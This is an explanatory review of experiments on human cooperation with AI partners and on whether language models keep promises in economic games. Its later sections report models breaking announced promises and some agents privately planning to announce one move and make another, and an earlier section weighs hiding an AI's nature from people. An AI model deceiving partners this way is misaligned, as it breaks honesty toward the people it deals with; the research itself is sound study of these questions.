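People agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41% of rounds with other humans, 38% with fair agents, 26% with cooperative agents and 17% with selfish ones. These are rough estimates, calculated by multiplying the share of rounds with an agreement by the share of agreements people kept. Fair agents almost matched humans because they secured more agreements. But people were still less likely to keep their promises to fair agents than to humans, so a machine penalty remained.

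The cooperative agents never broke an agreement, and participants rated them the most trustworthy partners, at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for fair agents and −0.6 for humans. Yet participants broke more than two-thirds of their agreements with the cooperative agents, taking advantage of a trustworthy partner as people did in the Trust game.

Wang and colleagues attribute the fair agents' success to strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. Many people behave this way, and the fair agents did too. Experts who read the agents' written reasoning concluded that the agents broke agreements mainly to avoid being exploited or ending up with an unequal outcome. On this account, an agent that might stop cooperating seems more like a person, so people treat it as they usually treat each other. They have no such reason to hold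 back from exploiting an agent that always cooperates.

Participants' beliefs about each other fit this explanation. After the game, they could earn a bonus by correctly guessing how often other participants had cooperated. The average guess was 54% for people facing fair agents, 39% with cooperative agents, 37% with humans and 22% with selfish agents. With cooperative agents, some participants expected others to return the kindness, while some expected them to exploit it. These guesses predicted a person's own cooperation better than any other survey answer. However, participants guessed after playing, and may partly have assumed that others had acted as they did.

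The researchers also claim that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke their promises. They fitted a curve to the data from all three kinds of agent. It predicts that about 32% of people's choices will be cooperative if the agents never break a promise, rising to a peak of 37% when they break nearly a fifth of them, and falling below 20% when they break 70%. But the experiment doesn't justify building agents that sometimes lie, because the researchers didn't vary the number of broken promises independently of the agents' character. The fair agents may have done better because of how they negotiated, or because people thought them more intelligent. Perceived intelligence predicted cooperation with agents, while perceived trustworthiness did not.

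The groups in the main comparison also differed in more than the type of partner they faced. The human pairs who knew they were facing humans played in Kunming in May 2024, whereas the people who knowingly faced fair agents played in Xi'an in March, and a larger share of them were women. Even setting these differences aside, the data are compatible with a penalty of up to 13 points for fair agents, as large as the one Karpus and colleagues found in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The evidence that people exploit unconditional kindness is better, because the cooperative agents' partners played in Kunming, like the human pairs, and the effect was much larger.

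Other work from 2026 suggests the penalty is not inevitable. Anwar and Georgalos found no penalty once partners could talk, and *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes that cooperation in mixed groups of people and AI depends on how members behave, not on whether they are human.

### When ChatGPT decides for someone else

A much larger experiment, reported in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), found a penalty in all five of its games. 2,905 people played the games online, and another 647 tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. In each pair of players, ChatGPT could decide in place of one person, who would still receive the money. The other person made two choices, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. The players did not talk, and they did not learn the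 results until the end.

In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide ten units of money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. In the coordination game, each player picks one of five planets, and both earn more if they pick the same one.

| Decision | When the partner decides | When ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting the partner (Trust game) | 74% | 62% |
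| Amount returned to a trusting partner, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperating in the Stag Hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Picking the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
| Amount offered in the Ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index of how much they tended to raise the players' payoffs. The index was 0.65 when ChatGPT took over at random and 0.69 with human partners, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect was small but consistent. It also appeared among people who had used ChatGPT before, and when ChatGPT's decisions reflected the partner's answers to seven personality questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency.

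A real person stood to lose money each time, so a lack of human victims cannot explain this penalty. Exploitation cannot explain all of it either, because people also cooperated less in the Stag Hunt, where a player gains nothing by cheating a cooperative partner, and were less willing to trust ChatGPT with their money. Both results suggest distrust, and participants did rate AI as slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. Karpus and colleagues found no such difference in expectations, perhaps because they had described their AI as reasoning like a human.

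The distrust was mostly misplaced. ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, though it was less reliable about returning money in the Trust game. In this version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who defected against ChatGPT received 8 units and the person it represented received 1, whereas both would have received 5 if the player had cooperated. ChatGPT's involvement raised average payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, but most of the benefit went to the player without its help.

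These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. The British participants saw only a label for each partner, so their decisions reflect the attitude people bring to a first meeting with an AI. The Chinese students had exchanged messages with the agents and saw the result of each round. A fair agent may be able to overcome people's initial distrust, but only if they can see how it behaves. The online experiment also asked people to decide about a human and an AI side by side, which could have encouraged them to treat the two differently.

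### Undisclosed delegation

In some versions of the experiment, participants could let ChatGPT decide for them. They did so 38% of the time when their partner could respond to this choice, and 41% of the time when the choice would stay hidden. More than half delegated the decision of whether to trust someone, while only about a quarter delegated in the Stag Hunt. These rates may overstate how much people wanted ChatGPT's judgement, because participants who delegated didn't have to write a justification.

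The people on the other side expected delegation to be common, yet they behaved almost exactly as they would with a human. The index of their decisions was 0.71, compared with 0.69 for a known human partner. They would have struggled to detect ChatGPT from its decisions alone. Raters who saw a human decision next to one of ChatGPT's identified the AI more often than chance only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. When they had written justifications to compare, they did better than chance in four of the five games.

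Uncertainty was not so harmless in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, by Atella-Suri and Kube (2026). In this experiment, humans made all the final decisions and some of them could ask an AI for advice. Groups of four played a public goods game. Each person had 20 tokens and could keep them or put some into a common pot that paid every member 0.4 for each token. With *g*ᵢ as person *i*'s contribution, the payoff was

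πᵢ = 20 − gᵢ + 0.4 × (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄)

Each contributed token leaves its owner 0.6 worse off but brings the group 1.6 in total. Each player ends up with 32 if everyone contributes everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributes.

The researchers compared two sets of people who were not allowed to use AI. The 81 who knew the ban applied to everyone contributed 9.53 tokens on average. The 80 who knew some of the others might use AI contributed 7.39, or 22% less. They also felt less close to the group members who might use AI, and thought others would consider a lower contribution appropriate.

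Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the opposite effect in a second game, in which the group's earnings depended on its least hardworking member. They thought people would expect AI to help others see that everyone would do best if they all worked hard. Instead, effort fell from 12.6 hours to 10.4. Participants could not have known what advice an AI would give. When the researchers tried the public goods game on two models, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant advised contributing nothing in 95 of 100 attempts, whereas Gemini 3 Fast advised contributing everything in 54.

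Unequal access is one likely reason that the possibility of AI involvement mattered here but not in the online experiment by Dvorak and colleagues. Atella-Suri and Kube's participants knew that others might have help they were denied, and may have resented this more than the AI itself. In the online experiment, everyone took a turn with AI support. The online experiment also had no group that played without any mention of AI, so it could not show whether the technology's presence made people less cooperative towards everyone. The German result needs to be repeated with more people, since the difference in contributions only just reached significance.

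### Whether to disclose an AI partner

The machine penalty makes disclosure an awkward choice for anyone who deploys an agent, because telling people they are dealing with a machine may make them less cooperative, and hiding it may leave both sides better off. Atella-Suri and Kube cite a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots drew more cooperation than humans did in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but lost that advantage when players learned they were bots. Dvorak and colleagues call their similar result paradoxical because transparency is supposed to reduce the harm AI does to society, yet it lowered payoffs more than anything else they tested.

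The case for disclosing anyway starts with consent. A person who cooperates because they think their partner is human has been misled about something that would have changed their decision. As Wang and colleagues note, hiding a machine's nature can amount to deception. It can also cost the misled person money. In the online Prisoner's Dilemma, if hiding ChatGPT's role leads someone to cooperate instead of defect, they lose 3 units and the person behind ChatGPT gains 4. The joint total rises by only 1 unit, and the rest of the gain comes from the person who was misled.

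Secrecy is also hard to maintain once an agent has to talk. In the Chinese experiment, students who knew only that their partner might be a machine could usually tell whether it was. If people start to suspect that any partner could be an AI, the penalty may extend to human partners too. Pairs of humans who were told they might be facing machines broke 54.5% of their agreements, while pairs who knew their partners were human broke 45.2%. The two groups were different students in different cities, so the comparison is weak, but it is consistent with the fall in contributions in Germany.

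A designer can also try to reduce the penalty without hiding that the partner is a machine. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game. Letting players either reward or punish each other increased cooperation with supposed machines but left the penalty in place, while letting them do both removed it. The combination worked especially well with supposed machines and poorly with supposed humans, so the gap closed partly because cooperation between people improved little. A designer who wants the most cooperation overall might therefore choose a different arrangement from one who wants machines and humans to be treated equally.

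Dvorak and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act requires transparency about AI-generated content, and argue that such rules need support from measures that build trust, such as rigorous independent testing of AI systems. Atella-Suri and Kube suggest clear disclosure rules, equal access to AI tools, or giving everyone the same AI advice. Neither team tested its proposals. The experiment by von Schenk and colleagues suggests telling people who benefits from the machine's earnings, as well as that their partner is a machine. This would probably reduce the penalty but not remove it, since the people who faced ChatGPT online cooperated less even though they knew its earnings went to another participant.

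## Talking before playing: a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2

In a laboratory experiment first reported in March 2026 and revised in October, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 participants play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each participant kept the same partner for a whole game, unlike in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, where people met a new partner in every round. Some participants played with each other, and others played with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025, knowing it was an AI. A single conversation before the game raised participants' cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%. People who could talk to the AI cooperated with it at least as much as people who could talk to each other cooperated among themselves.

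### Why repetition makes cooperation possible

Each round used the payoffs introduced earlier. Players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned 0. After every round there was an 80% chance of another round with the same partner, so a game lasts five rounds on average.

Nobody knew which round would be the last, so players could not reason backward from it to conclude that they should defect in every round. If both players know that a game ends after round ten, neither has anything to lose by defecting in that round. Since both will defect then whatever happens, they also have nothing to lose by defecting in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

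Suppose instead that both players follow a strategy called grim trigger, which means cooperating until the other player defects and then defecting for the rest of the game. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points.

A player who defects at once gets 37 points, followed by 17 in every later round:

37 + 0.8 × 17 / (1 − 0.8) = 105 points.

Defecting gains 7 points now and loses 13 in each round that follows. If δ is the probability of another round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 30/(1 − δ) is at least 37 + 17δ/(1 − δ), which holds when δ is at least 0.35. The threat is also credible, because once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Economists call such a pair of strategies a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is a best reply to the other's at every point in the game, even after someone has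 deviated.

However, both players defecting in every round is also an equilibrium, so a player has to guess which kind of partner they have. Suppose the partner follows grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. Playing grim trigger is then worth 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*), and always defecting is worth 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*). Grim trigger is better if *p* is above 27%. This threshold measures how much trust cooperation requires, and people in experiments tend to cooperate less when it is higher.

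Repetition therefore makes the Prisoner's Dilemma more like the Stag Hunt. There is a good stable outcome and a bad one, and players are unsure which one their partner expects. Cheap talk can help in such a game, even when players care only about their own points. In *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, Andres (2024) calculates a separate threshold for δ when players can talk first, and finds that it helps predict cooperation in the laboratory.

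### Four treatments

Anwar and Georgalos borrowed their payoffs, their continuation probability and much of their procedure from an experiment with human pairs, which Dvorak and Fehrler (2018) describe in *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty*. Each participant played seven games and took part in only one of four treatments:

- games with the AI and no chat
- games with the AI and one chat before the first round
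- games with the AI and a chat before every round
- games with another participant and a chat before every round

Participants could write whatever they liked. GPT-5.2 chose its move at the same time as the participant, using the conversation and the results of earlier rounds. The researchers reset it before each game, so it had no record of the previous one. They also did not tell it how many games there would be. Participants had to pass a quiz on the rules before playing, and one of their seven games, picked at random, determined their bonus.

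| Treatment | Participants cooperated, all rounds | Participants cooperated, first rounds | Both sides cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 48.9% | 57.7% | 45.3% |
| AI, one chat | 84.1% | 91.5% | 81.2% |
| AI, chat every round | 84.7% | 88.9% | 83.2% |
| Human, chat every round | 76.3% | 82.8% | 69.0% |

The machine penalty concerns participants' own choices. With a chat before every round, people cooperated 8.4 percentage points more with the AI than with another person, but this just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The difference shrank to 3 points in the last three games. A rough calculation from the reported p-value suggests that the results of those games are compatible with anything from a 7-point penalty to a 13-point advantage for the AI.

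The AI's lead was larger, at 14 percentage points, for the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, which also depends on the partner's choices. GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in essentially every game and rarely defected first, so most breakdowns began with the participant. Participants defected in 42% of their opening moves without a chat, but in fewer than 9% after a chat before the game.

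Defecting against GPT-5.2 was usually a mistake. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that in the games with chat, the model mostly followed either grim trigger or tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's previous move. Someone who defects once against tit-for-tat and then goes back to cooperating gets 37 points in the first round and none in the second. Cooperating in both rounds is worth 54 points, allowing for the chance that the game ends before the second. By contrast, people who exploited the AI in the one-shot game run by Karpus and colleagues gained by it.

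The effect of talking is large but not unusual. In *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, cited by Anwar and Georgalos, Andres (2023) let human pairs chat for 60 seconds before each game. This raised cooperation by 48 or 57 points, depending on how much a cooperator lost when the partner defected. Dvorak and Fehrler found an increase of 53 points. The increase with GPT-5.2 was smaller, at 35 points, partly because people who could not chat with it already cooperated half the time.

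### One conversation or many

In theory, more talk could make cooperation harder to sustain. Grim trigger works because players expect a defection to end cooperation for good. But if they can talk after a defection, both would do better by agreeing to start again, and a player who expects to be forgiven has less reason to cooperate. Game theorists therefore look for punishments that players would not want to renegotiate. In one example, the offender cooperates for a few rounds while the victim defects, and then both cooperate again. The victim has no reason to cancel this punishment because they benefit from it.

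Dvorak and Fehrler found no sign that this problem hurt people. In the treatments where players could see each other's choices, Anwar and Georgalos calculate that cooperation was 26% without chat, 79% with one chat before the game and 90% with a chat before every round. Repeated conversation seems to have helped people recover after a round in which both had defected. In the last three games, people who had chatted only once never went back to cooperating after such a round, while people who could still talk did so about three-quarters of the time. Such rounds were rare, so the three-quarters figure is very uncertain.

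With GPT-5.2, chatting before every round added only 0.6 points to the effect of a single chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that people have little to renegotiate with an AI that opens by cooperating and rarely defects first. Participants still defected in about 15% of rounds, so cooperation could have improved, but further conversation did not reduce that rate.

The contrast with human pairs may be less striking than it looks. Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs who chatted only once caught up with the others by the last of their seven games. According to the abstract of the published version, Dvorak and Fehrler (2024), one conversation is enough for high and stable cooperation when players can see what their partner chose. GPT-5.2's partners always could. Repeated conversation matters more when players can't see their partner's choices, because a bad result might be due to either betrayal or bad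 luck.

Differences in procedure also complicate the comparison. Anwar and Georgalos gave participants 180 seconds for a single chat and 120 seconds for each repeated one, partly to allow for the AI's response time. Dvorak and Fehrler, working in a different laboratory, allowed 120 seconds before the first round and 40 before each later one. They also added noise, so that each choice had a 10% chance of being scored as its opposite. This raises the trust needed to cooperate from 27% to 40%. Because of this difference, Anwar and Georgalos warn against comparing levels of cooperation between the two experiments.

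### Working out strategies from choices

Two people may cooperate equally often even though one would cooperate whatever happened and the other is ready to retaliate. To tell them apart, economists start from a list of possible strategies and calculate how well each explains a person's choices. Anwar and Georgalos's list has six: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, grim trigger, a milder trigger that punishes for two rounds, and "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice that turned out well and changes one that turned out badly.

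People make mistakes, so the method assumes that they depart from their strategy with some small probability ε. If a strategy correctly predicts *m* of a person's choices and gets *n* wrong, the probability of seeing those choices from someone who follows it is

(1 − ε)^m × ε^n

Suppose the partner cooperates, defects once, and then cooperates for three rounds. The person cooperates twice, defects once in reply, and then cooperates again. If ε is 5%, the calculation gives:

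| Strategy | Predicted choices (C = cooperate, D = defect) | Wrong predictions | Probability of the observed choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C | 0 | 0.77 |
| Always cooperate | C C C C C | 1 | 0.04 |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D | 2 | 0.002 |

Tit-for-tat is by far the best explanation. Researchers look for the population shares, and the value of ε, that make everyone's choices together most probable, rather than assigning each person to a single strategy in this way. A 40% share for tit-for-tat is therefore an estimate about the whole group.

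When people chatted before every round, an estimated 40% cooperated unconditionally with the AI, compared with 15% with another human. Tit-for-tat was the most common strategy between humans, at 40%. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people tend to reciprocate with each other and cooperate unconditionally with the AI. Since GPT-5.2 behaved much the same in every treatment, they attribute the differences to the human participants' behavior.

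The estimates are weaker evidence than the cooperation rates. In the example, the strategies could be told apart only because the partner defected. If the partner had always cooperated, tit-for-tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation would all have predicted the same five choices. GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so people who always cooperated with it seldom had a chance to show whether they would retaliate. Anwar and Georgalos acknowledge that cooperation seldom broke down, leaving little evidence to distinguish conditional from unconditional cooperation. The participants who defected and then had to respond to the AI's retaliation provide the most evidence about strategy, but they may not be typical.

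An earlier version of the paper gives another reason for caution. It had no human pairs of its own, so it used Dvorak and Fehrler's German pairs. Across all seven games with a chat before every round, the estimated share of unconditional cooperation with the AI was again 40%. In the last three games, it was only 12%, compared with 71% in the German pairs, which would mean people were *less* unconditionally cooperative with the AI than with each other. But overall cooperation with the AI hardly changed between the early and late games, so the drop from 40% to 12% is probably due more to unstable estimates than to a change in how people played.

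### Promises and threats

The conversations show how one chat with GPT-5.2 had such a large effect. To analyse them, Anwar and Georgalos wrote a program that searches for about 1,150 phrasings of promises, threats, questions and so on. The program agreed with their final human coding of a speaker's stated strategy 87% of the time on conversations they had not used to develop it. The two human coders had agreed with each other 77% of the time before they settled their differences.

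In the treatment with a single chat, the AI promised to cooperate in 97.5% of conversations and threatened to punish defection in 95.5%. It nearly always described a rule for the whole game, most often tit-for-tat. The participants talking to it made a promise in 39% of conversations, made a threat in 11%, and stated a recognisable rule in 21%. When people talked to each other, none made a threat, and only 3% of their contributions contained a rule. They mostly agreed on what to do in the coming round.

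Anwar and Georgalos then checked what speakers did after promising to cooperate if their partner did too. When the partner had just cooperated, or no round had been played yet, speakers cooperated in 94% of cases with a single chat and 98% with repeated chats. Threats were less reliable. Of the speakers who made a threat when their partner had just defected, only half defected in the next round.

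The paper's tables don't support its claim that participants kept their promises to a machine but carried out only half their threats. The tables pool messages from both sides, and nearly all of these promises and threats came from the AI. With repeated chats, people made only about 10 of the 520 conditional promises and 14 of the 558 threats, so at most 14 of the 108 threats in the test can have been theirs.

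The results are therefore mainly about GPT-5.2, which kept its promises to cooperate and punished less than it had threatened to. Some of the apparent leniency may come from how the test works, because an agent that responds to a defection with "I'll cooperate now, but I'll defect if you do it again" has made a threat but does not break it by cooperating in the next round.

There is much less evidence about whether people kept their word to the AI. Participants with repeated chats stated a rule 26 times and followed it in their next choice 22 times. This is encouraging, but there are too few cases to conclude much. When people played with other people, they cooperated after 85% of their promises and after 78% of contributions without a promise, so a promise was only weak evidence that someone would cooperate.

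### GPT-4, an unforgiving partner

Not every language model is as convenient a partner as an AI that opens with cooperation, explains its rule and sometimes forgives. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 and four other models play many kinds of two-player game for ten rounds, without conversation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 started by cooperating. If its partner defected once, it never cooperated again, even when the partner defected only in the first round and cooperated in the other nine.

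GPT-4's refusal to forgive a defection raised its own score but lowered the pair's total. In these games, each player earned 8 points when both cooperated, and a player who defected against a cooperator earned 10 and left the cooperator with nothing. Against a partner who defected only in the first round, GPT-4 finished with 90 points and the partner with 10. If GPT-4 had forgiven the partner, it would have had 72 and the partner 82. Both players also knew that there would be ten rounds, so permanent defection was an equilibrium.

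GPT-4's behavior also changed with small additions to the instructions. When the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it started cooperating again after a defection. When they told it that the other player would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected from the start and took as many points as it could.

GPT-4's other weakness was that it failed to take turns, which lowered both players' scores. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they go to the same event, the person who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If they go to different events, neither gets any points. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite, so when its partner took turns, the two ended up at the same event in only half the rounds. When the researchers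 asked GPT-4 to predict the partner's next choice, it was right from the fifth round onwards, so it had noticed the pattern but did not act on it.

Akata and colleagues dealt with this by making GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own. They then had 195 people play both games against either the ordinary version or the version that predicted first. Participants were told only that the other player could be a human or an artificial agent. Predicting first led to more successful coordination in the Battle of the Sexes and raised people's average score there. It also slightly increased mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, without affecting people's scores.

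GPT-5.2 may be more cooperative than GPT-4, but the two experiments don't establish this, since GPT-4 had no chance to talk and knew when the game would end. An unknown end might not have helped, because GPT-4 did not adjust when Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round. By contrast, Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, found that five small open models generally cooperated more than people do. When partners changed between rounds, people cooperated 28.5% of the time and several of the models more than 80%. A model like that would be easy to exploit, so people might well treat it differently from GPT-5.2.

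### Why there was no machine penalty

Repetition is one likely reason why people treated GPT-5.2 as well as they treated humans. In the one-shot games that produced a clear penalty, a person could take advantage of a cooperative AI without retaliation. Here, the AI could respond to a defection in the next round. But repetition alone does not seem to be enough. In a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, reported in Scientific American, people played 50 rounds with a bot. When it played openly as a bot, people cooperated with it less than with a human, although its strategy was better for both players. "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice," said Talal Rahwan, one of the researchers.

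Conversation alone isn't enough either. In Wang and colleagues' study, students talked to all the agents, but only the fair ones drew nearly as much cooperation as humans did. GPT-5.2 resembled those fair agents. It offered to cooperate, warned that it would retaliate, and largely did what it said. Anwar and Georgalos argue that people needed only a chance to agree on a rule with an agent that kept its word, not emotional language or repeated reassurance.

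This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that a single chat worked as well as many. The experiment did not test it directly, because GPT-5.2 had the same instructions throughout. Nobody talked to an agent that stated no rule, or to one that broke its stated rule.

Anwar and Georgalos also did not ask participants what they expected the AI to do. In *Human Trust of AI Agents*, Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of a study in which some people explained their choices in a strategic game by saying that language models reason well and, more surprisingly, tend to cooperate. If GPT-5.2's partners already held similar beliefs, those beliefs may explain some of their cooperation, but they cannot explain all of it, since people who never talked to the AI defected half the time.

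It is less clear that conversation *removed* a penalty, as the paper suggests, because there may have been none to remove. Testing this would have required human pairs who could not chat, and the study had none. Dvorak and Fehrler's pairs without chat cooperated only 26% of the time, well below the 49% with GPT-5.2, but their figure is a poor substitute because their experiment added noise.

Even the finding of equal treatment depends on a single group of human pairs, who cooperated less than one might expect. With a chat before every round, they cooperated 76% of the time. Dvorak and Fehrler's German pairs cooperated 90% of the time, although their game included noise, which should have made cooperation harder. In the earlier version, Anwar and Georgalos used the German pairs as their benchmark. Cooperation in the last three games was 82% with the AI and 99% between humans, and they concluded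 that people never came to trust the AI fully. With the new benchmark, cooperation was slightly higher with the AI than between humans.

The statistical reporting is also inconsistent. The paper defines an observation one way in its text and another way in the note to its main results table, and the numbers of participants in some of the message analyses don't match the treatments. The definition matters because one person's 30 choices are not independent, and choices within a human pair influence each other. A different method could move the 8-point difference to either side of the usual threshold for significance, but it is unlikely to overturn the 35-point effect of talking, which is more than seven times its standard error.

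## Whether language models keep the promises they make

GPT-5.2 kept nearly all its promises to cooperate with people in a game where a partner could retaliate in the next round. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models without that threat. Each model received a promise, a private opportunity to break it and an instruction to earn as much as possible. On average, the models broke the promise in 56.6% of the scenarios.

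### Dinner with a shared bill

The researchers used six games that last a single round, with groups of three, four or five players. One is the Diner's Dilemma, in which friends split a restaurant bill equally. An expensive dish gives a diner $10 worth of enjoyment and costs $8. A cheap dish gives $5 worth and costs $2. The payoff is the diner's enjoyment minus an equal share of the bill. With five diners, the payoffs are:

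| Orders | Payoff with a cheap dish | Payoff with an expensive dish |
|---|---|---|
| Five cheap | $3.00 | – |
| Four cheap, one expensive | $1.80 | $6.80 |
| Five expensive | – | $2.00 |

A diner who switches to the expensive dish gains $5 of enjoyment and adds $6 to the bill, but pays only $1.20 of the increase. That diner comes out $3.80 ahead whatever the others order, and each of the others pays $1.20 more. If everyone switches, each ends up with $2 instead of $3.

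In the Public Goods game, players again contribute to a shared pool. In the Tragedy of the Commons, they catch fish from a lake that collapses if they take too many. In Weakest Link, the group's reward depends on the player who makes the least effort. In one of the other two games, players decide whether to volunteer for an unpleasant task, and in the other, whether to go to a bar that is only fun when it is fairly empty.

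The researchers assigned each model its promise. The prompt stated what the model had "publicly announced" and what the other players had announced, then asked for the model's actual move and a brief reason. Any move that differed from the model's announcement counted as a lie. The researchers tested every combination of announcements, so all the models faced the same incentives to lie. However, the prompt was a model's only evidence that it had promised anything.

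### Who gains from a broken promise

Some of the broken promises were harmless. Suppose two people and a model share a lake whose fish stock collapses if they catch more than nine fish in total. The two people have each announced that they will catch four, and the model has announced two. If they all keep their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, it gets that fish and the others get four each. This counts as a lie, though all three do better than if the model had kept its word.

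Shi and colleagues therefore sorted the breaches by who gained, assuming that the other players kept their promises.

| Effect of the breach | How often models took the opportunity |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

They conclude that most models are more willing to break a promise when the group does not suffer. But the 38.4% average includes Weakest Link, where an agent that could profit from a harmful breach could always profit more from a harmless one. In the Diner's Dilemma and the Public Goods game, every profitable breach harms the group, and the detailed results imply that the models broke about 77% and 66% of the promises they could gain from breaking, close to the rate for harmless breaches.

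The overall figure of 56.6% also depends on which promises the researchers assigned. GPT-5 lied in 50% of the Diner's Dilemma scenarios and 83% of the Public Goods scenarios. A player who ignored its promises and always made the most profitable move would lie at the same rates, because that move contradicts half of the possible promises in the first game and five-sixths in the second. GPT-5 kept its promises in these games only when the promised move was also the most profitable one.

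Other models gave up some money to keep their promises. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept three of its 12 promises to order the cheap dish, and a little under half of its promises to contribute to the pool. Qwen3-30B, a small Chinese model, kept every promise to contribute.

### Whether the models knew

The researchers also had GPT-5.1 rate the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken promises. They conclude that most of the models usually broke promises without showing any awareness of doing so.

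The ratings support a weaker conclusion. Half of the explanations did not mention the announcement, and another 4% mentioned it without acknowledging the change. About 30% acknowledged the change in neutral terms, such as "reconsidering". The remaining 16% used words like "lie" or reasoned strategically about the announcements. Two small models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, wrote 45% of the explanations that did not mention the announcement. Five of the nine models acknowledged the change in most of their explanations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, caught five fish after announcing none, and wrote that there was "no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

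A model that doesn't mention its promise in its reasoning hasn't necessarily overlooked it. The prompt included a reminder of the announcement and called for only brief reasoning, and some companies filter the reasoning they release. In one published example, Qwen3-30B gave reasons for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded move was to catch five, which looks more like a malfunction than a decision to lie.

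### When models choose their own promises

*When Agents Lie*, a follow-up by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), let the models make their own announcements. Groups of five copies of the same model played the six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the group and then made its move. The table shows how often the agents made a different move from the one they had announced in four of the games.

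| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | 26.7% | 98.4% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 61.9% | 65.7% |
| Public Goods | 25.5% | 19.8% | 87.6% |
| Weakest Link | 15.3% | 0% | 25.0% |

Agents that lied often were not always selfish. At dinner, the GPT-5.2 agents usually announced cheap dishes and ordered expensive ones, while the Llama agents usually announced expensive dishes and ordered cheap ones. Both lied equally often, but the Llama agents earned nearly $3 each per round and the GPT-5.2 agents earned $2. Claude's agents all broke their announcements in the first round. After that they were mostly honest, because they announced the expensive dishes they ordered, and they still earned $2.

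When GPT-5.2 and Llama broke an announcement in this game, they had almost always planned to do so in their private notes beforehand. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that models often break promises without noticing. However, what a model writes about its promises depends on what the researchers ask, and the new prompt asked the agents separately what they would do and what they would say, which encouraged them to consider making the two differ.

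### Where talk raised cooperation

Neither of these experiments included games without announcements, so they can't show whether talking helped. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) made that comparison with four small open models. Pairs of copies of the same model played for ten rounds, without knowing how many there would be. In half the pairs, each agent sent the other a one-sentence, non-binding message before every round.

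The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift (the same structure as Chicken) and Harmony. In Harmony, cooperating is the best move whatever the other player does, so there is no dilemma. The table shows how often agents cooperated, first without messages and then with them.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44% → 91% | 48% → 92% | 50% → 94% |
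| Granite 3.3 8B | 48% → 76% | 57% → 86% | 53% → 85% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72% → 82% | 91% → 92% | 93% → 94% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70% → 80% | 87% → 86% | 86% → 86% |

Messages raised cooperation for all four models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift. They made almost no difference to Gemma and Falcon in the Stag Hunt and Harmony, where these models already cooperated most of the time.

The messages seem to have interrupted a mechanical habit in Qwen and Granite, and the large gains for these models had little to do with trust. Without messages, 92% of the Qwen agents and 83% of the Granite agents changed their move every round, even in Harmony, where nobody needs reassurance to cooperate.

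Unrelated text could have a similar effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed the agents' decisions with sentences such as "The sky is blue" in place of the partner's message. For Qwen, this reduced the expected rate of switching by 7 percentage points, compared with 13 for the real message. For Falcon, the unrelated text had about the same effect as the real message. Qwen switched more often when the same sentences appeared to come from its partner.

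The study did not measure whether agents kept their promises, so it does not contradict the high breach rates in the other experiments. It shows that small models can cooperate more when they exchange messages, but part of that benefit may not come from promises.

### Mistakes and excuses

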